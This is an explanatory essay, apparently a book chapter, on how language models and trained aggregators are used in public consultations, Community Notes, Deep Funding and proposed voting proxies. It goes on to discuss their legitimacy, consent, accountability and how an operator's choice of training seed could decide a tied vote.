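Governments have begun to use language models in open consultations, although these are exposed to fake participants. Officials may receive thousands of comments, which a model can sort or summarise in hours. People or ordinary software usually do the rest of the aggregation, so the model's influence depends on which steps it performs.

### Recovering from the Los Angeles fires

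California launched Engaged California, a platform for online public discussion, in February 2025, a month after the Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles. *Listening first*, by the California Office of Data and Innovation, describes the first phase, in which people affected by the fires commented on ten topics, including housing, infrastructure and emotional wellbeing.

The model's work came next. According to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, a group of policy, disaster relief and community leaders used their own expertise and generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options. Residents then discussed the options online and cast 3,977 votes, each on a scale from strong opposition to strong support. The options with the highest average support became the action plan:

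| Option | Average support |
|---|---|
| Bury power lines and make equipment safer | 92% |
| Improve water systems for firefighting | 87% |
| Strengthen emergency communication networks | 86% |
| Help people find financial support | 82% |
| Dedicate teams to support permitting | 82% |

The voting rule was therefore a simple average that anyone could recalculate. The language model's influence came earlier, when it helped determine what residents could vote on. Engaged California doesn't say how that work was divided between the model and the leaders. Residents couldn't vote a concern from the comments into the plan unless it was included in one of the 19 options.

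An average of 92% also doesn't mean that 92% of people agreed. If strong opposition counts as 0, neutrality as 50 and strong support as 100, an option averages 92 when 84% of voters strongly support it and the rest are neutral. It also averages 92 when 92% strongly support it and the rest strongly oppose it. The 3,977 votes on 19 options average about 209 per option, although the state had invited more than 3,000 people.

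The first phase had also revealed disputes, such as whether utilities should be publicly owned and whether recovery money should go directly to individuals. The five priorities settle neither dispute. Ranking by average support favours options that hardly anyone dislikes, which is reasonable for an action plan but tends to leave out the hardest questions.

It is hard to tell what the exercise changed. The California Governor's Office (2025) credited the first phase with early actions, including streamlined permitting technology. Engaged California lists many more official responses, but one of the first is an executive order on burying power lines that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2025, months before the vote. Jeffery Marino, the Office of Data and Innovation director who established the programme, and Micah Weinberg, who helped design it, wrote in a Los Angeles Times opinion piece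 that the plan was "visibly shaping decisions". They may be right, but both have an interest in the programme's success, and officials would probably have considered burying power lines after a devastating fire anyway. Weinberg's (2025) review of the pilot found both strengths and areas for refinement.

### When comments won't turn into votes

Engaged California's second round asked state employees how to make government more efficient. Over ten weeks, 1,469 of more than 247,000 employees left 2,477 comments. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* gives an unusually frank account of the analysis.

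The staff had planned to rank the most popular solutions. They used a language model to extract a problem and a solution from every comment so they could count how often each solution came up. But employees wrote long answers that mixed several ideas with examples, feelings and internal acronyms, and the extracted solutions were too varied to match up into the fixed list of options that a voting rule needs.

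The staff gave up on the ranking and published the comments sorted into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. Researchers sorted a random sample by hand to create the categories, and the model then labelled the rest. Most comments received four subthemes or fewer, but when the model couldn't place a comment, it sometimes assigned all 65. Engineers compared the model's labels with the researchers', made the model's instructions more specific, and labelled the remaining difficult cases by hand.

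Dropping the ranking was the right decision. A program could still have grouped the solutions loosely and counted them, but readers of the resulting top ten could not have known how much of the order came from the grouping.

### Californians on AI and work

The third round was the first that any Californian could join. The California Governor's Office announced it as a way to find out how AI is affecting people's work and what the state should do about it (*Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). A questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July 2026, and small group discussions followed (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026).

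As Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* explains, staff could ask a language model questions in plain language while comments were coming in, such as which themes were emerging. After the questionnaire closed, the model helped sort the comments for the final report. A dashboard also showed staff which regions and industries they had heard too little from. The state released the raw data, so outsiders can repeat the analysis with a different model and see whether the same themes appear.

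Newsom announced the report on 13 October 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how AI can be used safely. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people took part, in a state of about 39 million. That many responses can reveal concerns that officials had missed, but they can't show how common those concerns are, because people chose whether to answer the questionnaire.

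The findings are not binding. *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) quotes an executive order from May that tells state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable". The October announcement says the findings will help guide policy, but it names no policy they have already changed.

Later rounds should be easier to assess. On 19 September 2026 Newsom approved a bill that makes the programme part of state law from January 2027. The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026), requires an annual report on whether the state implemented earlier recommendations and whether they helped with the problem. It also bars outside organisations that help fund the programme from choosing topics or taking part. But the state has to run a deliberation only if the legislature or another state body funds it, or if the governor has declared an emergency.

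### Sorting consultation responses in the UK

The UK government's Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool with a narrower purpose. It sorts the free-text answers to a public consultation by topic, and officials use the results to write their analysis.

According to a record published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Consult uses a language model to generate a list of topics for each question and then assign topics to every response. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the topics might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Officials can then search and filter the responses on a dashboard. Consult doesn't recommend a policy, but the number of responses under each topic can easily look like a vote count.

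The first live test, in 2025, used a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. TechRadar's *Humphrey to the rescue* reports that Consult processed more than 2,000 responses to six questions and that people also reviewed every response. The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{2M + E + O}$$

Here *M* is the number of topic labels that Consult and the reviewers agree on, *E* is the number of extra labels that only Consult gave, and *O* is the number it omitted. A perfect score is 1. Consult scored 0.76, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the government's own account of the tool. If Consult and the reviewers each gave 100 labels, that score would mean they had 76 in common.

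Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and their changes to the rest had a negligible effect on the overall ranking of themes. These results are good enough for a first overview of opinion. But correcting Consult's labels is easier than choosing labels from scratch, and it makes it tempting to accept a plausible mistake. The median review time was 23 seconds per response, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*.

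A much larger test followed in August 2025. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation about health and disability benefits. Consult's labels matched the reviewers' labels more closely than the reviewers' labels matched each other. This doesn't show that Consult did better than people, because it could also happen if the reviewers started from Consult's labels. For example, if two reviewers each changed a random 10% of Consult's yes-or-no decisions about which topics apply, they would differ from each other on 18% of decisions but from Consult on only 10%. A fairer test would have people label some responses without seeing Consult's answers.

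Stable theme rankings also do little to protect unusual responses. If 20 people out of 2,000 describe a rare injury from a cosmetic procedure and Consult misses five of their responses, the theme will probably stay near the bottom of the ranking. If the model never creates a theme for the injury, officials may not learn about it unless somebody reads the original responses.

This matters more as officials read fewer of the responses themselves. When the UK government announced the Scottish results, it said that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response individually, though they would always review the themes and how responses were sorted. Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test* reported that the department also wanted more evaluation at the time before a wider rollout. The UK government's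 *Innovation and prototyping* reports later tests on several other consultations, also to inform that rollout.

One of the most prominent uses so far was in a review of the water industry. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government says this helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, but that doesn't show that the responses, or the way Consult sorted them, affected what it decided.

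The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute developed a tool similar to Consult for the department's 55 or so consultations a year. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool CAT evaluation* covers this tool.

### A million votes in Bowling Green

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on residents' comments from a consultation that Bowling Green, Kentucky, held in early 2025. Local leaders expected the population of the surrounding county to double by 2050 and wanted to know what residents hoped for. Residents submitted short ideas online and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's ideas. The organisers counted nearly 8,000 participants, about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes.

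The process used a language model only after the voting. People screened out ideas that were off topic or repeated earlier ones. The voting ran on Polis, an open-source platform that uses standard statistics to group participants who vote alike and to find ideas that appeal to several groups. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then used the company's Gemini language model to sort the ideas into topics and write summaries.

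This division of labour is sensible because, although a summary can misdescribe an idea, anyone can check the summary against the idea's original wording and vote totals. In the Los Angeles process, by contrast, a model helped write the options before anyone voted.

Participants cast an average of about 130 votes each, so a typical resident saw only about 3% of the ideas, chosen by the software. At least 80% of voters agreed on more than 2,000 ideas, an encouraging result for a politically mixed area. However, residents could support new parks, more doctors and better roads without saying which should come first, and the county couldn't pay for everything they supported. County leaders received the results as material for a long-term plan, but still decided what to build.

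### How Community Notes chooses what to show

In Community Notes, a system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A trained model then determines which notes everyone sees, and no editor has to approve the result.

X publishes the code. The central formula predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

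$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The term $\mu$ is a general baseline, and $i_u$ reflects how generous the rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Training infers this scale from which people tend to like the same notes, without any labels for who belongs to which camp. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product $f_u f_n$ is positive and the predicted rating is higher. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for the rater's viewpoint. In the basic published version, a note appears publicly if $i_n$ reaches 0.40.

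A simplified example shows why agreement between camps matters more than the number of favourable ratings. Suppose raters are at either +1 or −1 on the scale, all are equally generous, and $\mu$ is 0.3. A hundred people rate the first note. All 80 from one camp find it helpful, and none of the 20 from the other do. The formula fits these ratings exactly with $f_n$ at 0.5 and $i_n$ at 0.2, so the note stays hidden. Only 20 people rate the second note, ten from each camp, and eight in each camp find it helpful. Here $f_n$ is 0 and $i_n$ is 0.5, so this note appears, though both notes have 80% approval. Another thousand favourable ratings from the first camp wouldn't help the first note.

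Training also penalizes large values, more heavily for $i_n$ than for $f_n$. When a shared viewpoint could explain a note's popularity, the model therefore tends to attribute the popularity to that viewpoint. X has added further models and checks around this formula.

This is a learned aggregator, since the numbers come from training, but it isn't a deep neural network. It has no layers and doesn't use the notes' text. It also violates anonymity on any single note. If one person from each camp swapped ratings on the first note, the note would still have 80 favourable ratings out of 100, but its helpfulness would rise slightly because one of them would now come from the other side.

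Independent researchers have mostly found the published notes accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen, Desai and colleagues checked a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received a note with similar posts that didn't, and found that reposts fell by almost half once the note appeared.

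Over a post's whole lifetime, however, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) found no clear reduction in overall engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that notes arrive too late to stop the early spread.

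Most proposed notes never appear. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. X hadn't shown the note to all users on 209 of them. Requiring agreement between camps makes it harder for one side to take over the system, but it also lets either side block a true note on the subjects that divide them most.

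In July 2025 X began a trial that lets AI programs write notes as well. People still rate the notes, and the same kind of scoring determines which ones appear. A language model can therefore draft a note and a much simpler trained model can select it for publication, with people contributing only the ratings.

### Dividing money and casting votes online

Deep Funding uses human judgement more sparingly. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and others proposed it in late 2024 as a way to divide money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on. There are too many projects for a committee to assess each one, so anyone may enter a model that proposes a weight for every project. Human jurors then judge, for a sample of pairs, which project contributed more and by how much.

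The jurors' answers determine which models count. If a juror says that project B is worth *k* times as much as project A, a model that gives them weights $w_B$ and $w_A$ receives a penalty of

$$\left(\ln \frac{w_B}{w_A} - \ln k\right)^2$$

Suppose the juror says that B is worth three times as much as A. A model that gives B 30% of the money and A 10% gets no penalty, while one that gives them 20% each gets a penalty of about 1.2. The final weights come from the model, or mixture of models, that best fits all the jurors' answers. Buterin describes the general idea as AI being the engine and humans the steering wheel.

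The squared penalty is also a voting rule, as in the example of five people grading three proposals. If nine jurors consider two projects equally valuable and a tenth says that one is worth 1,000 times as much, the best-fitting model gives that project twice as much money as the other. An absolute penalty would follow the median juror and give both projects the same amount. A low penalty shows only that a model predicts what jurors would say. If the jurors overrate well-known projects, the winning model will learn to overrate them too and apply that preference to thousands of projects no juror examined.

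Other proposals would have AI agents vote in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members usually vote on spending and rules with digital tokens. Many members never vote because there are too many proposals to read. The NEAR Foundation, which supports another cryptocurrency network, said in 2025 that it was developing digital twins to vote for absent members. In early 2026 Buterin suggested that a personal language model could infer its user's views from their writing and conversations, cast routine votes, and ask the user about important questions where it was unsure.

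These would be proxy models like those tested in Brazil, but their votes could move real money. The published evidence so far is about a different kind of agent. *DAO-AI* (2025) built a single AI voter, gave it more than 3,000 past proposals, and found that its choices agreed strongly with the actual results. But DAO proposals usually pass, so an agent that always voted yes would also agree with most results. The study also doesn't show whether an agent can represent a particular member, especially one who often votes against the majority.

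Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI "minister" called Diella in September 2025. Its announced task was public procurement, not aggregating preferences, so it doesn't belong with these cases.

### Who had the last word

The government tools have mostly left decisions to officials, much as the Pittsburgh food charity's software left the choice of recipient to a dispatcher. The models that make decisions themselves are in online systems, where some publish notes or divide funds and proposed ones would cast votes.

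| Case | The model's task | Role | Who or what settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles fire recovery | Helping to turn comments into 19 options | Drafting | Residents' votes set priorities, and officials decide what to do |
| Californians on AI and work | Exploring and sorting comments | Advising | State officials |
| Consult | Creating topics and labelling responses | Advising | Officials and ministers |
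| Bowling Green | Sorting ideas and summarising them after the vote | Advising | County leaders |
| Community Notes | Scoring notes | Deciding | The model's score, under rules that X sets |
| Deep Funding | Setting each project's weight | Deciding | The weights that best fit the jurors' sample |
| Personal voting agents (proposed) | Casting a member's vote | Deciding, for that member | An ordinary count of all votes |

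Of these systems, Consult is the most likely to gain influence over decisions without a formal change in its role. Officials who have read every response can notice when a topic is missing or the labels misrepresent what people wrote. Once they rely on the dashboard instead, they can correct only the mistakes they happen to look for.

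## Is a collective decision legitimate if a network made it?

Accuracy alone doesn't give a network the right to make decisions for other people, including those who disagree. Philosophers call this right *legitimacy*. A neighbour who works out exactly what a household needs, takes money from its bank account and buys it may choose well, but she has no right to make that choice. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that researchers have written extensively about whether automated decisions are fair, but much less about why the people who control the systems are entitled to make those decisions.

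### The case for delegating

The best-known proposal for delegating votes to software is augmented democracy, which the researcher César Hidalgo put forward in 2018. Each citizen would have a digital twin that predicts how they would vote on every bill before parliament. Hidalgo thinks the main obstacle to direct democracy is a shortage of attention. In his TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, he cites a median turnout of 67% in presidential elections around the world, 42% in elections to the European Parliament, and 24% in New York's most recent mayoral election at the time.

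Making it easier to vote hasn't solved the problem of low participation. In his FAQ *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo describes a website where Madrid residents can decide how to spend millions of euros (€30 million in one round). Only a few proposals get more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site has asked the public about Senate bills for over a decade and receives only a few thousand votes on each.

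In Hidalgo's design, people choose which data to give their twin, such as questionnaire answers or reading habits, and can withdraw the data at any time. They pick a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, and can correct it when it is wrong or switch to another. Each person's data stays in a separate store, so no single company holds everything. Hidalgo compares the amount of delegation to a dial. If every twin copies the votes of its user's elected representative, the result is the same as today's democracy. Turning the dial up lets the twins make more decisions themselves.

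Such a system could also recover detail that elections lose. As Gudiño-Rosero explains, parties offer bundles of policies, which saves voters effort but forces them to accept the whole bundle. The loss can be surprisingly large. Suppose parties X and Y disagree on three issues, and everyone votes for the party they agree with on most of them:

| Share of voters | Health | Housing | Transport | Votes for |
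|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 20% | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 20% | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 40% | X | X | X | X |

Party Y wins the election with 60% of the vote, although on each of the three issues, 60% of voters prefer X's policy. If voters decided each issue separately, they would adopt all of X's policies, and twins could cast those votes without taking up voters' time.

Even inaccurate proxies can give a better result than a real vote with low turnout. Suppose that 60 of every 100 residents are tenants, who all support a rent law, and 40 are owners, who all oppose it. If 15% of the tenants and 40% of the owners vote, the law loses by 16 votes to 9. Now suppose proxies vote for the 75 people who stayed at home and are right 80% of the time about both groups. Support rises to about 55 out of 100, and the law passes, as it would have if everyone had voted. (This depends on the proxies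 being about equally accurate for both sides.)

Language models can also include people whom official language shuts out. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes an EU-funded project that develops tools for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that 92% to 96% of the sentences in the European Parliament and United Nations documents it examined needed simplifying. A model can rewrite "life expectancy at birth" as how long babies are expected to live, and can help people describe their experience in a form that officials will take seriously.

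The philosopher Richard Arneson's *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) judges procedures entirely by their results. A vote gives a person power over others as well as over their own life. On Arneson's view, nobody has a basic right to such power, so an arrangement that distributes it is justified only if it produces better results than the alternatives. If a network's decisions served everyone better, people who insisted on voting themselves would be claiming a right to impose worse decisions on their neighbours. *AI, democracy, and the importance of asking the right questions* (2021) argues for using AI to replace democratic systems with better alternatives.

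In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher rejects judging procedures by their results alone, because that standard could justify treating witnesses cruelly if doing so led to more accurate verdicts. He also rejects ignoring results, so he considers both the results and the procedure itself.

When a decision is about preferences, the group may also have no single standard, as the 19 voters showed, so "better by the group's own standards" may not be a neutral test. The case for judging a network by its results is strongest where every reasonable measure agrees, as in the vote on the rent law.

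### Citizens cannot inspect the reasons

Danaher uses the word *algocracy* for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He doesn't mean that machines seize power, and he intends the word to be neutral. His argument against it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
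2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher thinks people need to understand more than a system's general purpose, though they don't need to follow every line of code. If software chooses whose taxes to audit, people must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, not just know that it looks for likely evaders. This is difficult because companies and governments often keep these factors secret, trained models form rules that even their programmers can't explain, and each program usually interacts with many others.

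Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defends a related requirement called *publicity*. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those who have power over them are using it legitimately. The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a reason for this in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People disagree about what is fair and tend to favour their own interests, so they need to be able to see that a decision treated them as equals. Suppose a network chooses to build a hospital in the north of a county. Residents of the south can't tell whether more people wanted it there or whether the network chose the north because it was listed first. They could reasonably suspect the latter, since networks trained to copy voting rules don't always treat options alike.

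Defenders of delegation can answer that existing institutions are opaque too. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* notes that legislative committees, administrative agencies and central banks already make many decisions with little direct public involvement. Human voters don't give reasons either, and the secret ballot protects their right not to.

This reply works better for proxies than for networks that act as voting rules. Voters don't have to explain their choices, but anyone may ask how officials counted the votes, and observers can often watch the count. Replacing the count with a network takes away something people could check. A proxy replaces only a private choice, so the public loses little by not knowing how it decided, but the person it represents loses more. If her proxy votes against a bypass, she needs to know whether the vote was based on her own answers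 or on how people of her age and region usually vote.

The comparison with legislatures also has limits. A committee may agree on a bill in private, but its members can face questions in public and lose their seats. Public questioning puts no pressure on software, and voters may be unable to remove the people who run it.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies differently to Danaher, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. If so, tests of a system's results could sometimes replace an explanation. For example, a council could rerun the hospital decision with the sites in a different order and publish what happened. But such tests catch only violations that show up in the results. If people have a right to know why they lost, an unexplained decision violates that right even when the result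 is fair.

Danaher doubts that letting people review the algorithm would help most citizens, because only experts could do it, and everyone else would have to trust them. He is also sceptical of relying on a personal AI assistant to explain the system to its user. In mixed teams of people and computers that played chess in the early 2010s, top human players were sometimes a handicap because they second-guessed the computer. A citizen with an excellent assistant might likewise make better choices by deferring to it, without understanding those choices any better.

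Koster and colleagues avoided much of the problem with their shared pool by turning the network's solution into a readable formula, but no short formula can summarise thousands of written opinions.

### A prediction of consent is not consent

A surgeon who can predict with 95% accuracy which patients will agree to an operation still has to ask them. Doctors rely on predictions about what an unconscious patient would want only because the patient can't answer.

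Consent is something a person does, and an accurate forecast that someone would consent doesn't put them under the same obligation. A vote that a proxy network casts without its user's knowledge is only a forecast. If a decision gets its authority from members' consent, such votes can't give it that authority.

This argument is weaker than it seems. People who vote against a law must obey it too, so the legitimacy of elections can't depend on everyone consenting to each result. But the losers at least had the opportunity to vote, and either used it or chose not to. A proxy that fills in the ballot of someone who stayed home also makes it impossible to tell a deliberate abstainer from a supporter.

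The best reply is that people can give a proxy general authority to vote for them, as shareholders do for a company's annual meeting. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) argues that personal proxies build on an idea from representative democracy, which exists because people can't all be present for every decision. Users could give their proxies instructions and override votes they disagree with. This is real consent, and it may be enough for minor decisions.

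The right to override a proxy is less useful, however, when the proxy casts many votes. Suppose it casts 1,000 votes a year and is right 90% of the time, so 100 votes are wrong. If checking a vote takes ten minutes, checking all of them takes about 167 hours, or four working weeks, and people use proxies because they lack time. A user who checks 50 votes at random will find about five mistakes and leave the other 95 uncorrected. It helps if the proxy flags votes on which its confidence is low, but that doesn't catch the wrong votes on which its confidence is high.

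Authorisation also has to be voluntary, but members could come under pressure to accept a proxy. Suppose 700 members of a 1,000-member organisation have proxies that vote on every decision, while the other 300 each vote in person on a tenth of them. Those 300 make up 30% of the members but cast about 4% of the votes. Some will probably accept a proxy because they would otherwise have almost no influence.

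Ratification by the whole group takes less effort. Proxies could select a budget, which members then accept or reject in an ordinary vote. The members would make that decision themselves, although whoever built the proxies would still influence which budget they voted on. A group can only hold such votes on a few important decisions a year, and those are the decisions for which people least need a proxy.

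None of this counts against Hidalgo's own proposal, which is more modest than the title of his talk suggests. He wants unofficial, non-binding experiments in which each person would see their twin's votes privately and the public would see only totals. He also wrote that the technology wasn't yet good enough to build competent twins. Using predictions only to inform people requires permission to use their data, but not their consent to a result.

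### The value of taking part

A group might lose the benefits of deciding together if it delegates to a proxy, even a perfect one that everyone has authorised. Suppose the residents of a street meet to discuss parking, and one of them explains that her husband's carer has nowhere to park. Some neighbours change their minds, and the rest at least understand why she will be upset if she loses. Political participation teaches people about each other and gives them an equal part in running their common affairs, and a proxy can produce the same parking plan without doing either.

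*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* similarly grants that AI may be very good at aggregating preferences, but argues that politics isn't like chess or economic optimisation. It urges developers to explore how AI can promote human understanding and deliberation.

One reply is that few people attend such meetings now, so a proxy would usually stand in for someone who would not have attended. Representation was always partly a way to spare people the work of governing themselves directly. If proxies handled routine matters, citizens could spend their time on important ones. Hidalgo also hopes a "congress of avatars" would encourage debate, with newspapers or universities publishing how the twins would vote on gun law or a wealth tax.

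This is plausible, but people who save an hour by using a proxy may spend it on something other than politics. Representatives also do work that a twin doesn't. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* notes that James Madison wanted a legislature to "refine and enlarge the public views". A legislator can question a witness, change her position, and offer support on one bill in return for a change to another. A twin that learns from past answers represents the opinions its user held before the debate began.

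Hidalgo gives an example in which 30% of people support a bill, 25% reject it and 45% abstain. He says its drafters would have to keep rewriting it until it had enough support. But somebody still has to find the compromise, because the twins can't do that by voting.

Making participation easier may even make deliberation worse. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, an essay on initiatives that citizens put to a popular vote, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that AI makes these votes easier to organise and more frequent by helping campaigners draft laws, mobilise supporters and tailor their persuasion. In his fictional example, an AI-run campaign in 2029 gets a mass deportation law onto the ballot within weeks, and it passes with 58% of the vote. The example illustrates a danger but doesn't measure how likely it is. It also shows why the number of votes people cast is a poor measure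 of how democratic a country is.

Taking part also matters more for some decisions than for others. Few people would lose much by letting a proxy vote on a library's new name. But when a town is deciding whether to close its only hospital, the public meeting may matter as much as the vote.

### Is democracy short of information?

Digital twins could help governments learn what people want, but critics argue that democracy's bigger problems are unequal power and a lack of trust, which better aggregation doesn't address. Suppose 70% of a town's residents want the council to make landlords carry out repairs. The council already knows this but does nothing, because landlords fund its members' campaigns. A network that measured residents' support more precisely would not make the council act.

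The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on deliberation and on choosing participants by lot, and should instead study how enduring publics, meaning groups of citizens who stay politically connected, shape collective behaviour. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a companion piece by one of the essay's authors, says that democracy can at best moderate struggles for power so that they produce civil peace and some good policies, but can't replace them with disinterested debate. A reviewer in the Australian magazine Inside Story argues that better data won't win back citizens who no longer believe institutions.

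Sometimes, though, politicians do fail to hear people. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* describes Team Mirai, a Japanese party that used an AI chatbot to listen to voters. The party chose to represent people sceptical of the tax cuts its rivals promised. It won 11 seats and almost 7% of the vote, more than double its target. The chatbot apparently helped the party find a group that others had neglected, but the result doesn't show how many votes the chatbot won it.

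Even here, better information mattered because a party used it to compete for power, and more than three million people voted for its candidates. Digital twins can't replace this participation, because a predicted majority can't join a strike, gather in a town square or vote a council out of office. The chatbot's design also limited what people could discuss, so whoever builds such a tool has some control over which views it collects.

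### What years of delegation might do

A group could be satisfied with every decision its proxies make and still be worse off after ten years. The University of Kaiserslautern's *New paper on digitization and democracy in Politische Vierteljahresschrift* summarises an essay on this danger. The essay argues that relying on machines only because they perform well creates the conditions for paternalistic power and dependence.

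The most familiar worry is that people will lose political skills they no longer use. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this kind of loss in medicine, among endoscopists in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% before AI was introduced to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Judging policies is also very different from spotting growths, and most citizens have less practice to lose, so the loss of political skills is still a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

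There is more direct evidence that software can change the preferences it is supposed to measure. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. It influenced both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. The experiment didn't establish whether such effects last for years.

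If a proxy's suggestions change people's opinions, its mistakes could go unnoticed. Suppose 40 of 100 people support a policy, and their proxies advise those 40 and 20 of the opponents to vote for it, which makes the proxies 80% accurate. If half of the misjudged opponents accept the suggestion and come to agree with it, support rises to 50 and accuracy to 90%, even though the model hasn't improved. A developer who checks accuracy only against users' current opinions would count this as progress. Collecting some people's opinions before they see any suggestion would reveal the change.

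*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that states and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. A government needs citizens to work and pay taxes, and soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. If AI took over most of this work, the institutions would have less reason to respond to human interests. People could gradually lose influence even if elections continued as before and no AI system tried to take power.

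Learned aggregators would remove one small part of that dependence. A council that wants to know public opinion now has to persuade residents to take part, and they can refuse or organise a boycott. If it can simulate their answers, it no longer needs their cooperation. Most of the argument concerns work and taxation, which voting software hardly affects. The argument is also a forecast about whole societies, which no experiment with proxies could confirm. A group can easily guard against its own part of the problem by requiring a minimum number of real votes before any result counts.

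### Would people accept it?

In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain surveyed attitudes to AI in government. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75% of respondents in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in the United Kingdom.

According to CNBC's report at the time, the researchers asked how people would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, so someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians could easily have said yes. The question also didn't specify whether the AI would predict each citizen's vote or follow its own judgement. The survey came before ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed considerably since.

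A Twitter poll about Hidalgo's talk split 47% in favour and 53% against. He notes that TED's followers are unusually interested in technology and that many thought the question was about software that would choose a politician for them, which he doesn't propose.

People are also wary of AI in a more limited role. Sharoff summarises a study in which 1,850 people in Germany assessed how useful AI would be for various tasks in a public deliberation. They were less willing to take part when AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI, but they hadn't seen anything an AI had written. Participants in the Habermas Machine's experiments read its statements and slightly preferred them to those of human mediators. People can dislike the idea of an AI mediator and still like its work, so a council using one could get good ratings from participants while sceptics stay away.

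Public acceptance shouldn't settle whether a decision is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt criticise theorists who confuse the two. People may accept a system that has no right to its power, or reject one that does. A group can use acceptance to judge whether its members are likely to comply, and for that the losers' views matter most. A more useful survey would ask people whether they accepted a network's decision after it had gone against them on something they cared about, and compare their answers with those of people who had lost an ordinary vote.

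## Who answers for the result, and what does the law require?

People who lose an ordinary vote can ask for a recount, and they know which officials to ask. A learned aggregator's result depends on many choices that are not put to a vote. Its operator controls the list of options, the training data, the objective, the prompt, the model version, and the random numbers used in training.

### How an operator can pick the winner

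Suppose nine councillors rank three sites for a new library:

| Councillors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | North | Centre | South |
| 3 | Centre | South | North |
| 3 | South | North | Centre |

Each site gets 9 points under the Borda count, and the pairwise majorities form a cycle.

The council counts the ballots with a neural network that copies the Borda count and always names one site. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Networks trained from different seeds can agree on almost every election and still break this tie differently. Suppose each seed is equally likely to produce a network that picks any of the three sites. An operator who wants Centre and trains five networks from different seeds then has an 87% chance that at least one will pick it. The operator installs that network and deletes the rest.

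Nobody has altered a ballot, and rerunning the installed network will return Centre every time. A hand count would reveal the tie but would not show that other networks were deleted. If the network had learned a rule of its own, like the ones trained only on axioms, there would be no hand count to compare it with.

The council can make this much harder by fixing the network before anyone votes. The operator publishes a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the network's weights. Changing any weight would almost certainly change the hash, so an auditor can check after the vote that the council used the same network. An operator who can guess how nine councillors will vote could still choose a seed in advance, so the council also needs a rule for ties. A network that treats all councillors and all sites alike would give the three sites equal scores, and the council could then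 draw lots in public.

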